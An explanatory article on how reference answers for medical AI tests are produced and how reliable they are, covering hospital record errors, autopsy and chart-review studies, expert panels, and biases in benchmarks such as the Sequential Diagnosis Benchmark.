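# Clinician review of medical AI test data: double review, accuracy checks and the limits of diagnostic ground truth

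## What is a reference answer in a medical AI test?

A medical AI system takes in information about a patient, such as a written history, a scan or blood results, and returns a diagnosis, a treatment plan or advice. Many current systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. Researchers test a system on cases that already have an answer recorded as correct, and count how often the system's answer matches it. The recorded answer is the reference answer, which machine-learning researchers more often call the label or the ground truth. The reference standard is the procedure that produced this answer, such as a biopsy, months of follow-up or a meeting of senior doctors.

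The reference answer is usually somebody's judgment. In *Measuring Diagnoses*, which describes how a hospital stay becomes a diagnostic code, O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005) point out that hardly any diagnosis is certain, even one that a pathologist makes at autopsy.

### One patient, from admission to dataset

In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, with a cough and a slight fever. She talks about the cough because it bothers her most. She doesn't mention that she has slept propped up on three pillows for two weeks, which would have suggested a heart problem, and the doctor doesn't ask. So an error can enter before anyone has run a test.

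A ward team hears crackles in both of a patient's lungs, sees a hazy patch on her chest X-ray and records pneumonia. The next morning, a blood marker of heart strain comes back high. The team adds a diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid, to her antibiotics but doesn't change the diagnosis. Pneumonia remains the ward diagnosis, meaning the one the treating doctors record. A ward diagnosis can be wrong because the doctors ordered the wrong test, lacked the right one or misread the result.

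She improves, but because she had both drugs, her recovery fits heart failure about as well as it fits pneumonia. Her chart is also a problem for anyone building a test of treatment decisions, because it shows what the doctors gave her, which may not be what they should have given her.

On the fifth day she goes home with a discharge summary that reads "chest infection". A hospital coder turns those words into an entry from the International Classification of Diseases, the catalogue that hospitals use for billing and statistics. The code depends heavily on the doctor's wording. O'Malley and colleagues give the example of a stroke patient whom one doctor describes as having an intracerebral haemorrhage and another as having a cerebrovascular accident. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different codes. A code can also stand for a condition that the doctors only considered, as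 the tutorial *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* notes. Codes assigned by clinicians themselves are not much more reliable. For *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, reviewers in four Tasmanian emergency departments judged only 66.8% of such codes accurate, though they called just 4.3% incorrect.

Months later, a research team wants to use her case in a test. An abstractor, someone who copies selected facts from a medical record into a structured form, enters her history, examination and results. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled the published evidence and found errors in 6.57% of fields. In a project with formal training and continuous checks, the rate was between 1.04% and 2.57%. In her case, the abstractor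 leaves out the blood marker, and a physician who checks the case against the chart adds it back. The physician can't add the detail about the three pillows because it was never recorded in the chart.

Two senior doctors then read her file and decide that she had acute heart failure, possibly triggered by a chest infection. They could be wrong, since they never met her and have only the file. The dataset also has only one field for the diagnosis, so it records "acute heart failure" and omits the possible infection.

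Finally, an AI system reads the same case text and answers "decompensated congestive cardiac failure". A doctor would recognise this as the same condition as the reference answer, but a program that only compares the wording would mark it wrong. If the research team had kept the ward diagnosis as its reference answer, even a perfect grader would have marked it wrong.

### Counting right and wrong

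Among ten patients like her, the ward diagnosis and the senior doctors' diagnosis might agree in eight. The ward's routine and the senior doctors' review are two reference standards, and each produces its own set of ten reference answers. An AI system that always repeats the ward diagnosis would score ten out of ten against the ward's set and eight out of ten against the senior doctors' set.

Doctors usually consider more than one disease. The differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. For this woman, it might be heart failure, pneumonia, then a clot in the lung. Researchers can also ask an AI system for such a list. If the reference answer is first on the list for six of the ten patients and in the top five for nine, the system scores 60% when only the first answer counts and 90% when any of the top five counts.

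Other measures come from tests with a yes-or-no result. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test picks out. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. The US medical regulator, the FDA, in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), works through an example with 220 people:

| | Disease present, by the reference standard | Disease absent, by the reference standard |
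|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 44 | 1 |
| New test negative | 7 | 168 |
| Total | 51 | 169 |

Sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86.3%, and specificity is 168 out of 169, or 99.4%. Prevalence, the share of the whole group that has the disease, is 51 out of 220, about 23%. All three figures depend on the column totals, which the reference standard alone determines. If it has put a few people in the wrong column, the calculations will not reveal the error.

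Prevalence matters because it changes what a positive result is worth. In an example that Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, use, 200 of 1,000 people have a heart disorder. The test finds 160 of them and raises 100 false alarms among the 800 healthy people, so 160 of its 260 positive results are right, about 62%. Now let only 20 of the 1,000 have the disorder, and keep sensitivity and specificity as they were. The test finds 16 of the 20 and raises some 120 false alarms, and only about one positive result in nine is right. (Keeping the two fixed is a simplification. In practice they move with how patients present and which tests they have already had, as Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, stress.)

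A language model that may name any disease has a separate sensitivity for each disease. To calculate it for heart failure, for example, researchers take all the patients whose reference answer is heart failure and work out what share the model also assigned to heart failure.

### Four kinds of test material

Not all medical AI tests are based on hospital cases. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) assembled *Medmarks*, a public collection of 30 medical tests that gives a good overview of the field, and ran it on 61 models.

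Exam questions are the oldest and simplest test material. The test portion of MedQA has 1,270 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exams, and the reference answer is the option that the answer key marks as correct. The patient is usually fictional, so there is no actual disease to misdiagnose. The question writer can still mark the wrong option as correct or include two defensible options, and medical advice can change after the question is published. Warner and colleagues note that the best models have largely mastered the older collections of exam questions, which makes those models hard to tell apart by their scores.

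Published case reports are articles in which doctors describe a single patient, often because the case was unusual. In a test built from these reports, the reference answer is the final diagnosis or treatment given in the article. MedR-Bench, the dataset behind *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025), has 1,453 such cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. Rare diseases account for 491 of the 957 diagnosis cases, a much larger share than an ordinary ward would see. For *MedCaseReasoning* (2025), a similar dataset, physicians reviewed 100 cases and judged whether the final diagnosis was faithful to the article and whether a reader could reasonably infer it from the case text. This is a useful check of the dataset, but it doesn't establish whether the diagnosis in the article was correct.

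Tests built from hospital records come closest to daily practice, which includes common diseases and unfinished notes. One example is MIMIC-CDM, which uses MIMIC, a large research database of patient records. In such tests, the reference answer may be the ward diagnosis, the discharge code or a panel's later decision, and a reader has to find out which. Researchers need permission to use MIMIC records, so Warner and colleagues left MIMIC-based tests out of their collection. This restriction also makes the answers harder for outsiders to check than answers to exam questions.

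The last kind has no single right answer. HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health. To grade the AI system's replies, physicians wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria that earn or lose points. Suppose a user writes that her mother is breathless and can't lie flat. A reply might earn points for urging same-day medical care and lose points for suggesting leftover antibiotics. The rubric serves as the reference answer, and nobody needs to know what the mother has. Rubrics have different errors from the other kinds of reference answer. A criterion may reward advice that other good doctors would reject, or the list may omit what mattered most.

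### Setting the answer and grading the response

In these tests, clinicians decide what the correct answer is and judge whether a particular response matches it. These are separate jobs, and a phrase like "checked by doctors" can refer to either. When a test uses a rubric, writing the criteria is part of the first job and applying them to a response is part of the second.

A mistake in the reference answer affects every system tested on that case. A system that answers correctly loses a point, and one that makes the same mistake as the doctors gains a point. The error always favors the same wrong answer, so running the test again or hiring more graders doesn't remove it. Correcting the reference answer once fixes the case for all later tests, and researchers who kept the old responses can rescore them.

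A grading mistake affects one response from one system. If graders make mistakes at random, many of them cancel out over a few hundred cases, and the main harm is that small differences between systems are lost. If graders consistently favour a style, such as long and confident prose, systems that write that way score higher, and the ranking can change even when every reference answer is right. Automated grading also goes wrong. Warner and colleagues noticed early on that their software was failing models that had picked the correct multiple-choice option but ignored the formatting instructions, so they wrote a more tolerant grader. For open-ended replies they relied mostly on AI judges, language models that grade another system's answers, and found that some newer models have enough medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers. They consider this both a benefit and a problem. It helps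 when the judge is right, but the score then no longer measures agreement with the test's published reference answers.

The same doctors can both write the reference answer and grade the AI's answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) reports a South African hospital study in which pairs of specialists first agreed on a diagnosis, then scored an AI system's answer to the same case from 1 to 5. This arrangement makes sense because they already know the case well. But if their diagnosis is wrong, they will probably mark down a correct AI answer, so their grades are not an independent check on their diagnosis.

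### What "gold standard" claims

Doctors often call a trusted procedure the gold standard. Bossuyt and colleagues distinguish that term from "reference standard", which means the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. A gold standard would be a reference standard that is never wrong. Calling a procedure the gold standard is therefore a factual claim that its error rate is zero, which researchers can test by comparing the procedure with a better one, if one exists.

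Most conditions have no single error-free test, according to *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013), so researchers use substitutes. A composite reference standard combines several test results by a rule set in advance, for example a bacterial culture together with a genetic test for the same germ. In a panel diagnosis, a group of experts weighs all the relevant information on each patient and decides whether the patient has the condition. According to the FDA, even the "best available method" is determined by opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators, which can change over time.

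In endometriosis, tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The gold standard for diagnosing it was long a surgeon looking directly at the lesions, but recent guidelines from a European and an Australasian medical society no longer give surgery that status, mainly because imaging has improved (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The problem with the 'truth'*). Surgeons can also miss the disease. They can't see through the wall of an ovary that contains a cyst, and pathologists have found endometriosis in tissue that looked normal during the operation.

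To test how well imaging detects inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root, researchers compared X-rays of teeth from human cadavers with slices of the tissue itself. A single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions that the tissue confirmed, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. Yet *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems for this task, and in 34 of them the reference answer was either a human reading of the same image the system had seen or of unclear origin. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same images and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans. The FDA advises reporting "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" when a test is compared with anything less than a reference standard, since two methods can agree with each other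 and both miss the disease.

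## How far can a hospital record be trusted as the correct diagnosis?

Hospital records are the obvious source of reference answers because hospitals record a diagnosis for nearly everyone they treat. To estimate how many of those diagnoses are wrong, researchers have compared them with a better reference standard, mostly either an autopsy or a fresh reading of the whole chart by physicians trained to look for errors. Most of their estimates lie between 7% and 30%. The range is wide mainly because the researchers studied very different patients, and partly because they counted different things as errors.

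### Autopsies

Pathologists usually classify differences between autopsy findings and the doctors' diagnosis on the Goldman scale, described in *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine*. A class I error is a major missed diagnosis that would have changed the treatment and might have changed whether the patient survived. A class II error is a major missed diagnosis that would not have changed the treatment. Classes III and IV cover minor missed diagnoses. "Major errors" here means classes I and II together.

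The best-known estimate comes from a 2003 review by the physician Kaveh Shojania and three colleagues, who pooled 53 series of autopsies from four decades. In the median series, 23.5% of autopsies revealed a major error and 9.0% a class I error, but the rate of major errors ranged from 4.1% to 49.8% across the series.

Doctors often object that autopsy studies overstate diagnostic error because pathologists see only the puzzling deaths. *Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) reports that by 1994 fewer than 6% of non-forensic deaths in the United States were autopsied, down from 40% to 50% a generation earlier, which leaves room for such selection. To address the objection, the 2003 review modelled how the error rate changes with the share of deaths autopsied. For an American hospital of the time, the estimated rate of major errors was 24.4% if about 5% of deaths were autopsied, roughly the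 national average, and 8.4% if every death was.

Shojania calls the effect of selection modest, and cites studies in which doctors had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would surprise them. A threefold difference doesn't look modest, though the 8.4% figure is an extrapolation. Even at 8.4%, doctors would have seriously misjudged about one in twelve of the patients who died.

Later series are consistent with the idea that error rates depend on which deaths are selected for autopsy. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* reports major errors in 10.1% of cases from an intensive care unit where 53.3% of deaths went to autopsy. *Factors associated with misdiagnosis* reports a rate of 30% in a series where only 14% of 2,076 deaths went to autopsy. *Diagnostic errors in fatal medical malpractice cases in Shanghai, China* reports 51.5% among deaths that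 had led to malpractice disputes. The patients also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

It is less clear whether diagnosis is improving. The 2003 review estimated that major errors fell by about a fifth per decade. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* also found a decline, across 1,800 autopsies in East and West Berlin, but the rate was still 27.1% in 2008. The series with the 14% autopsy rate found no fall over 14 years.

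None of these figures transfers directly to a dataset of ordinary admissions. People who die in hospital tend to be sicker and harder to diagnose than people who go home, and a missed diagnosis can itself cause death. Both factors push the error rate found at autopsy above the rate for all admissions. But autopsies can also miss errors, because they mostly find conditions that leave physical traces. An autopsy will show a clot in the lung, but not why someone fainted months earlier.

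Shojania adds that a diagnosis missed while the patient was alive isn't necessarily a mistake, since the disease may have looked like something else or been undetectable with the available tests. This matters a great deal when judging the doctors but not when testing an AI, because the reference answer is wrong whether or not anyone was at fault.

### Charts read again by trained physicians

Most hospital patients survive, so researchers have to judge their diagnoses from the chart. *Diagnostic Errors Are Common in Seriously Ill Hospitalized Adults* (Colliver, 2024) describes the largest study of this kind, run by Andrew Auerbach, a hospital physician in San Francisco, and his colleagues. The team randomly selected 2,428 patients at 29 American academic centres from more than 24,000 adults who, in 2019, had died in hospital or moved to intensive care after admission. Two physicians read each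 chart, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 550 patients (23%), and judged that errors harmed 436 of them and contributed to 121 of the 1,863 deaths in the sample.

The 23% is surely too high for hospital patients in general, because everyone in the sample had done badly. The senior author, Jeffrey Schnipper, says in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *New Research Identifies High Rates and Common Causes of Diagnostic Errors* (2024) that the study does not give the overall frequency of errors. The team pushed the figure in the opposite direction by leaving out patients who went to intensive care straight from the emergency department, so as to exclude misdiagnoses made there.

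Most of the errors counted in the 23% were delays, such as calling in a specialist too late. In many of these cases the team did reach the right diagnosis, so the discharge summary may well be correct. If a test takes its reference answers from discharge summaries, the share of wrong answers would then be below 23%. If it takes them from admission notes, the share could be higher, because a first diagnosis can be wrong without anyone having made an error.

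Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, come closer to a general rate. Two experienced internists independently read the charts of patients admitted in 2022 to the general medical wards of five Swiss hospitals, in random order, until they had at least 50 patients with an error. Of the 347 patients reviewed, 52 (15%) had an error, defined as a missed opportunity to make a correct diagnosis in time, so the rate again includes delays. In all four cases that the paper describes in detail, the diagnosis was delayed but the doctors eventually found the disease.

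A similar study at a single American hospital found a diagnostic error rate of 7%. Marx and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their broader definition of error, which counts a missed opportunity even when no final diagnosis was reached. Their sample also had a higher proportion of patients with dementia, delirium or mental illness than the whole group of admissions, and these patients had about twice the odds of an error.

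The reviewers' judgments are uncertain too. The two internists agreed on 86% of the charts, but mostly on charts where neither saw an error. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.43. Kappa tends to be low when one of the two answers is rare, and a statistic less affected by this gave 0.84. Both internists saw an error in only 18 charts, and another 32 counted as errors only after a discussion with senior colleagues.

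Chart reviewers can overcount diagnostic errors because they know the outcome, which makes faint clues seem obvious. Marx and colleagues tried to limit this by reading each chart in chronological order. Reviewers can also undercount errors, and nothing in the method corrects for that. If nobody looked for the true disease, the chart may contain no trace of it, and two careful reviewers will agree that there was no error. Reviewers can also miss errors when patients received the correct diagnosis at another hospital.

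The same diseases recur across studies of diagnostic error. In the autopsy series with the 14% autopsy rate, infections accounted for 48% of the major errors, and heart and vascular disease for 30%. These two groups were also the most common on the Swiss list. Ahmed and Niven note in *Another Step in the Journey to Combat Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* that sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was the diagnosis most often involved in the American study. *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* names lung disease as the most frequent source of disagreement in South Africa. These conditions are common, so any test built from general hospital records will include many cases of them.

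### How a wrong diagnosis stays in the record

In 40 of the 52 Swiss patients with an error, the doctors thought of the correct diagnosis too late or not at all. In 31, they ordered a necessary test late or never. Schnipper points out that each failure contributes to the other, because a doctor who hasn't thought of a disease won't order the test for it, and a wrong or misread test then influences what the doctor considers next. A missing test is worse than a wrong result for someone using the chart later, because they can at least question a wrong result.

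Doctors can also keep a working diagnosis despite evidence against it. One Swiss patient arrived with a fever, a rapid pulse and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and started antibiotics. A blood test then suggested a clot, and when the patient's blood pressure fell during the night, the doctors attributed it to a clot in the lungs. By morning the skin had changed further and the pain was out of proportion to the visible signs. Surgeons operated for necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin. If the patient had died before the operation and no autopsy had been done, the chart would probably still have listed a skin infection and a suspected clot.

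Copying text between notes can make a diagnosis look better supported than it is. Doctors often start today's note from yesterday's text, so "pneumonia" may appear in six consecutive notes even though someone made the diagnosis only once. A program that counts mentions, or a tired reader, can treat these as six separate confirmations.

Hospital records often omit the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Marx and colleagues could identify a cause of error only where somebody had documented it, so most lapses of thought or communication stayed hidden. Records also tend to leave out how strong the evidence was. A radiologist may write that a scan is consistent with one disease but can't rule out five others, and the ward may then record only the first. Shojania remarks that doctors lose sight of how often a diagnosis rests on a clinical impression and a few basic blood tests. That is often enough,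 since several studies found that history and examination alone lead to the right diagnosis in 70% to 80% of patients. But in a spreadsheet, a diagnosis made this way looks the same as one proved by biopsy.

Billing codes introduce further errors, even when clinicians choose them, as in Tasmania. Long lists of codes also make it harder to choose a single reference diagnosis for each patient, and the Swiss patients with a diagnostic error tended to have longer lists. They had a median of 19 active codes, against 13 for the others.

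### What treatments and outcomes can prove

A patient's recovery after treatment does not necessarily confirm a doubtful diagnosis. A patient who took the drug for disease A and recovered may not have had disease A.

Shojania describes a case in which this reasoning failed. A 45-year-old man with a developmental disability came to an emergency department with sudden, severe abdominal pain. His mother said he'd had similar pain the year before, when doctors diagnosed renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone. The emergency physician again diagnosed renal colic, but also considered gallstones and planned an ultrasound if the pain did not respond to treatment. Two injections of a painkiller eased the pain considerably, and the man went home without a scan. His mother found him dead the next morning. The autopsy revealed a perforated stomach ulcer and widespread infection of the abdominal cavity.

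The painkiller would have eased pain from a stone or an ulcer, so the relief was not evidence for either diagnosis. The relief also removed one reason for ordering the scan.

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Take the woman who might have pneumonia or heart failure, and who received both an antibiotic and a diuretic. Say the two diagnoses start out equally likely, and that on both drugs 90% of pneumonia patients and 85% of heart failure patients improve. After she improves, the probability of pneumonia is

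$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 0.51,$$

which is hardly different from the 0.5 before treatment. Now suppose she had received one drug only, and that it helps 80% of patients with the first disease and 10% of patients with the second. The same sum gives 0.89. Recovery is informative to the extent that the patient would not have recovered under the rival diagnosis, and that includes recovering with no treatment at all. (All these percentages are invented.)

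Another of the Swiss cases is more informative. A patient whose mind had been failing for two weeks improved rapidly on an anti-seizure drug. The improvement supports the diagnosis of epilepsy, but an electrical recording of the brain had already pointed to it before treatment.

Prescriptions have a separate weakness as reference answers, because the doctors may have given the wrong treatment. The patient with necrotizing fasciitis received a full dose of blood thinner because an iodine allergy ruled out the usual scan and the doctors could not exclude a clot. A reference answer based on the drug chart would include a blood thinner in the correct treatment for someone who needed an operation. The decision may still have been reasonable given what the team knew that evening. A reviewer could not judge this from the drug chart alone, because it does not record what information the doctors had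 at the time, which alternatives they considered or why they rejected them.

Outcomes such as death or readmission are better recorded than diagnoses. If the task is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, the record gives a reliable reference answer. Readmission is less certain, because the patient may have been readmitted to a different hospital.

However, these outcomes are a weak check on the diagnosis. Of the 52 Swiss patients with a diagnostic error, 48 left hospital alive and 19.2% were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 16.3% of the patients without an error, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bad outcomes are also weak evidence of a wrong diagnosis. In the American study, the reviewers linked only about one death in 15 to a diagnostic error. A researcher who kept only the diagnoses of patients who did well would therefore discard many correct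 diagnoses and keep most of the wrong ones.

### When follow-up helps

Follow-up is most useful for checking a diagnosis when the disease will eventually become obvious. A patient with a missed stroke, for example, often comes back with an unmistakable one. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* starts from these later admissions and looks back for missed diagnoses. Among 122,289 stroke admissions, the researchers found 11,884 (9.7%) with an earlier emergency visit that might have been a missed chance. They estimated that 4.0% of admissions would have had an earlier visit anyway, for unrelated reasons, and subtracted these to get 5.7%. The method needs no review panel and can cover huge numbers of patients, but it gives only a group rate. It can't identify which of the 11,884 visits were real misses, so it can't correct any one patient's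 record.

Fainting is harder to diagnose with certainty, since most people who faint recover within moments and no later event confirms the diagnosis. Syncope, the medical term for fainting, is a brief loss of consciousness when too little blood reaches the brain. It may come from a harmless reflex, a drop in blood pressure on standing up, or a dangerous heart problem. van Wijnen, Gans and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, followed 101 patients with suspected syncope for a year at a Dutch university hospital, excluding those with an obvious serious cause.

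Each patient received three diagnoses. The emergency doctors made the first, which the researchers copied from the discharge letter, as a dataset builder would. A research physician who didn't know that diagnosis made the second after taking a long, structured history, examining the patient and measuring blood pressure lying and standing. A specialist syncope clinic made the third after a year. If all three matched and the clinic was at least 80% sure, the researchers accepted the diagnosis as correct. The other 42 cases went to an outside committee of a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist, who saw everything gathered over the year. They agreed on 19 before meeting to discuss the other 23. Seven patients ended up without a diagnosis.

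| Diagnosis | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Emergency doctors, from the discharge letter | 65% |
| Research physician, same visit | 80% |
| Syncope clinic, after one year | 89% |

A better history and blood pressure measurements on the first day closed more than half of the gap between the discharge letter and the one-year diagnosis. The emergency doctors had measured blood pressure on standing in only 40% of patients. They recognised 8 of the 14 cases of orthostatic hypotension, in which blood pressure falls after standing up, and none of the 4 cases of a briefer form that appears within seconds. The research physician found all 14 cases and 3 of the 4 briefer ones, but also wrongly diagnosed orthostatic hypotension six times.

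The discharge letters were least reliable when they diagnosed heart trouble. Emergency doctors attributed ten of the faints to the heart, and the final diagnosis confirmed two. They missed no heart case. This looks like caution, which is good for patients, but it means that "cardiac syncope" in a discharge letter can mean only that the doctors were worried about the heart. Van Wijnen and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that experts with no responsibility for the patient may be too ready to call a borderline case harmless.

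The 65% for the emergency doctors counts the seven patients without a final diagnosis as misses. Without those patients, the figures are 70% for the emergency doctors and 86% for the research physician. A larger problem is that 59 cases never reached the committee. In those cases the emergency doctors' own diagnosis helped to set the reference answer, which is called incorporation bias, and all 59 counted as correct by rule. They account for most of the 66 diagnoses that the emergency doctors got right. Among the 42 cases that the committee did examine, the emergency doctors were right in 7. Those were the difficult cases, so that rate should not be expected to hold in general. But if the committee had examined the other 59 and overturned five, the 65% would have fallen to 60%.

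A year of follow-up also adds confusion, since a patient who faints again in month eight may be fainting for a new reason. The clinic's confidence in its diagnoses helped predict which ones the committee would change. The committee changed one of the 34 diagnoses the clinic called certain, one of the 48 it called highly likely, and eight of those it called likely. Most hospital datasets record the diagnosis but not the doctor's confidence in it, which would help a test builder decide which cases to send for review.

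### Published cases

Cases published in journals avoid much of this problem. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has long printed clinicopathological conferences, teaching sessions in which a doctor reasons through a difficult real case before colleagues present the finding that settled it, often a biopsy or a specific laboratory test. The diagnosis is therefore usually far better supported than one taken from a discharge summary.

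*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, a test that a Microsoft team built from 304 of these cases published between 2017 and 2025. The AI system, or a human doctor, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask questions and order tests before giving a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case, including the answer, provides each finding only on request. An AI judge then compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, where a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

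The best version of Microsoft's system solved 85.5% of the cases. Twenty-one generalist doctors, working on the 56 most recent cases without search engines or other outside help, solved an average of 20%.

The cases have better answers partly because of how the journal selects them. It picks cases that are hard and instructive, and a case that nobody ever solved would be poorly suited to a teaching session. Patients like the seven in the Dutch study, whom three experts could not diagnose after a year, have almost no chance of being included, and neither do people with little or nothing wrong. Nori and colleagues state that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a benign complaint, and that they therefore could not measure how often the system would find disease where there was none. A system could do well on this test by always favoring serious diagnoses, which would lead to a great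 deal of needless testing in an emergency department.

The test also needs a way to answer requests for investigations that the original doctors never carried out. In early trials, the reply "not available" revealed that a question was off track, so the language model now invents a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the model's replies, both real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. However, the invented results are generated on the assumption that the published diagnosis is right. If one of the 304 published diagnoses is wrong, the invented results will tend to agree with it, and a doctor who suspected the true disease and ordered the right test could get a misleading result.

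The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) calls the journal cases highly unusual and confusing, but the new version adds 325 records of emergency admissions, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The system solved 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases. Generalist doctors solved 36.1% of the journal cases, this time with reference materials, and 46.8% of the emergency cases.

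The emergency records partly address the complaint that the journal cases are too exotic, and the system keeps its lead on them. But their reference answer is the outcome documented in the hospital's own records, a weakness that the journal cases mostly avoid. When the system and the record disagree about one of these 325 patients, there may be no biopsy to show which is right.

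## How does a panel of senior doctors settle a diagnosis?

Without a biopsy or another decisive test, researchers usually ask an expert panel of two or more doctors to decide what the patient had. Two systematic reviews describe how such panels work. Bertens and colleagues examined 81 studies published up to May 2012. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues continued the search to October 2022 and covered another 318 in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (*Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, 2025). Of these later studies, 31% tested AI or other software.

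There is no standard procedure. In the earlier review, 67 of the 81 studies (83%) left out information another team would need to repeat the panel's work, and only 29 mentioned how the panel handled disagreements. Reporting is still poor. Kellerhuis and colleagues couldn't tell how the panel reached its decisions in 21% of the later studies.

### Choosing the members

Panels most often had two members in the earlier studies and three in the later ones, where the number ranged from one to 20. A panel of two, like the pairs of specialists in the South African hospital study, has no majority when its members disagree, so it needs another way to decide. Kellerhuis and colleagues often found no explanation of the method used. No one has established how much accuracy each extra member adds.

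The mix of fields on a panel may matter more than the number of members. Doctors with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more of them only makes a mistake look better supported. Yet 63% of the later studies drew each panel from a single field and only 23% mixed fields, according to the preprint by Kellerhuis and colleagues.

The experts on a diagnostic panel can vary widely in experience. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014) describes a panel procedure tried out at a Dutch memory clinic. Three experts, from neurology, geriatrics and psychiatry, judged the files of 11 patients who might have had a disease that causes dementia. The least experienced expert had about a year of clinical practice, and the team afterwards recommended a minimum of three years.

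One of the experts also recognised a patient from the clinic, and the team now advises against inviting anyone who has dealt with the patients directly. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature*, a study of a blood test that tells bacterial from viral infections, instead put each patient's own attending physician on a panel of three. The attending physician knows things that were never recorded in the file but has already committed to a diagnosis, so one of the three votes in effect goes to the ward diagnosis.

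### What the panel sees

In nearly all the studies that Bertens and colleagues examined, the panel worked from a written summary, so somebody else decided what it read. Only nine studies also supplied raw material such as the original scans. In the Dutch pilot, only one of the three experts thought the information was sufficient, and two would have liked to see the patient.

About a quarter of the earlier studies gave the panel information from follow-up. This usually improves the diagnosis, but knowing the outcome can also mislead panels, as it can chart reviewers, through hindsight bias. A panel deciding what the patient had should see everything, but later events distort its judgment when it has to decide what a doctor or an AI system could have concluded on the first day.

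Suppose the breathless woman whose ward team recorded pneumonia comes back a month later with unmistakable heart failure. A panel that knows this will probably find the first-day signs of heart failure more convincing than they were. Its diagnosis will be right, but it will judge too harshly an AI system that saw only the first day's results and ranked heart failure second.

Handels and colleagues tried to keep the two questions apart. Their experts first judged each patient on the information from the first visit. After the software locked those answers, the experts saw two years of follow-up and judged again. The separation wasn't complete. On a scale from 0 to 10, the experts gave an average of 5.7 for how far their first diagnosis had influenced the later one. They may also have remembered the follow-up while debating the first-visit diagnosis, because the group discussion came only three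 days after the private judgments.

The same problem affects tests of symptom checkers, apps that suggest what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. *Symptom checkers*, a critique of the evidence behind these apps, recommends that a panel of clinicians review each user's case after a set period and decide what disease the user had and what they should have done. This is a good way to establish the disease, but hindsight can mislead the panel on the second question. If a headache turns out to have been a brain haemorrhage, staying at home looks reckless, even if nearly everyone with the same symptoms would have been fine.

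Researchers also have to decide whether the panel may see the tested system's answer. Showing it risks incorporation bias, as in the Dutch fainting study, but the panel may lose useful evidence without it. Kellerhuis and colleagues think it is hard to predict which does more harm, so they recommend hiding the answer as a precaution. The panel saw it in 18% of the studies they examined.

A panel loses less information when researchers hide an AI system's answer than when they hide a new blood test result, because the AI reads the same file as the panel and adds no new measurement of the patient. The answer could still draw attention to something the panel overlooked. Bertens and colleagues describe a way to keep that benefit, called staged unblinding, which was used in two of the 81 studies they reviewed. The panel records a diagnosis without the system's answer, then sees the answer and records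 a diagnosis again. Researchers can score the system against the first set of diagnoses and compare the two sets to see how far its answer swayed the panel.

In one veterinary study, the AI's own readings helped set the reference answers it was judged against. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI program with veterinary radiologists on X-rays of dogs and cats. According to a commentary under the same title (Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues, 2025), the study had 50 cases and 11 radiologists, with fewer than six radiologists per case on average. It classed each finding as normal or abnormal by the majority opinion of those radiologists and the AI. If four radiologists split evenly over a shadow on the lung, the AI's reading would decide the reference answer and so be correct by definition.

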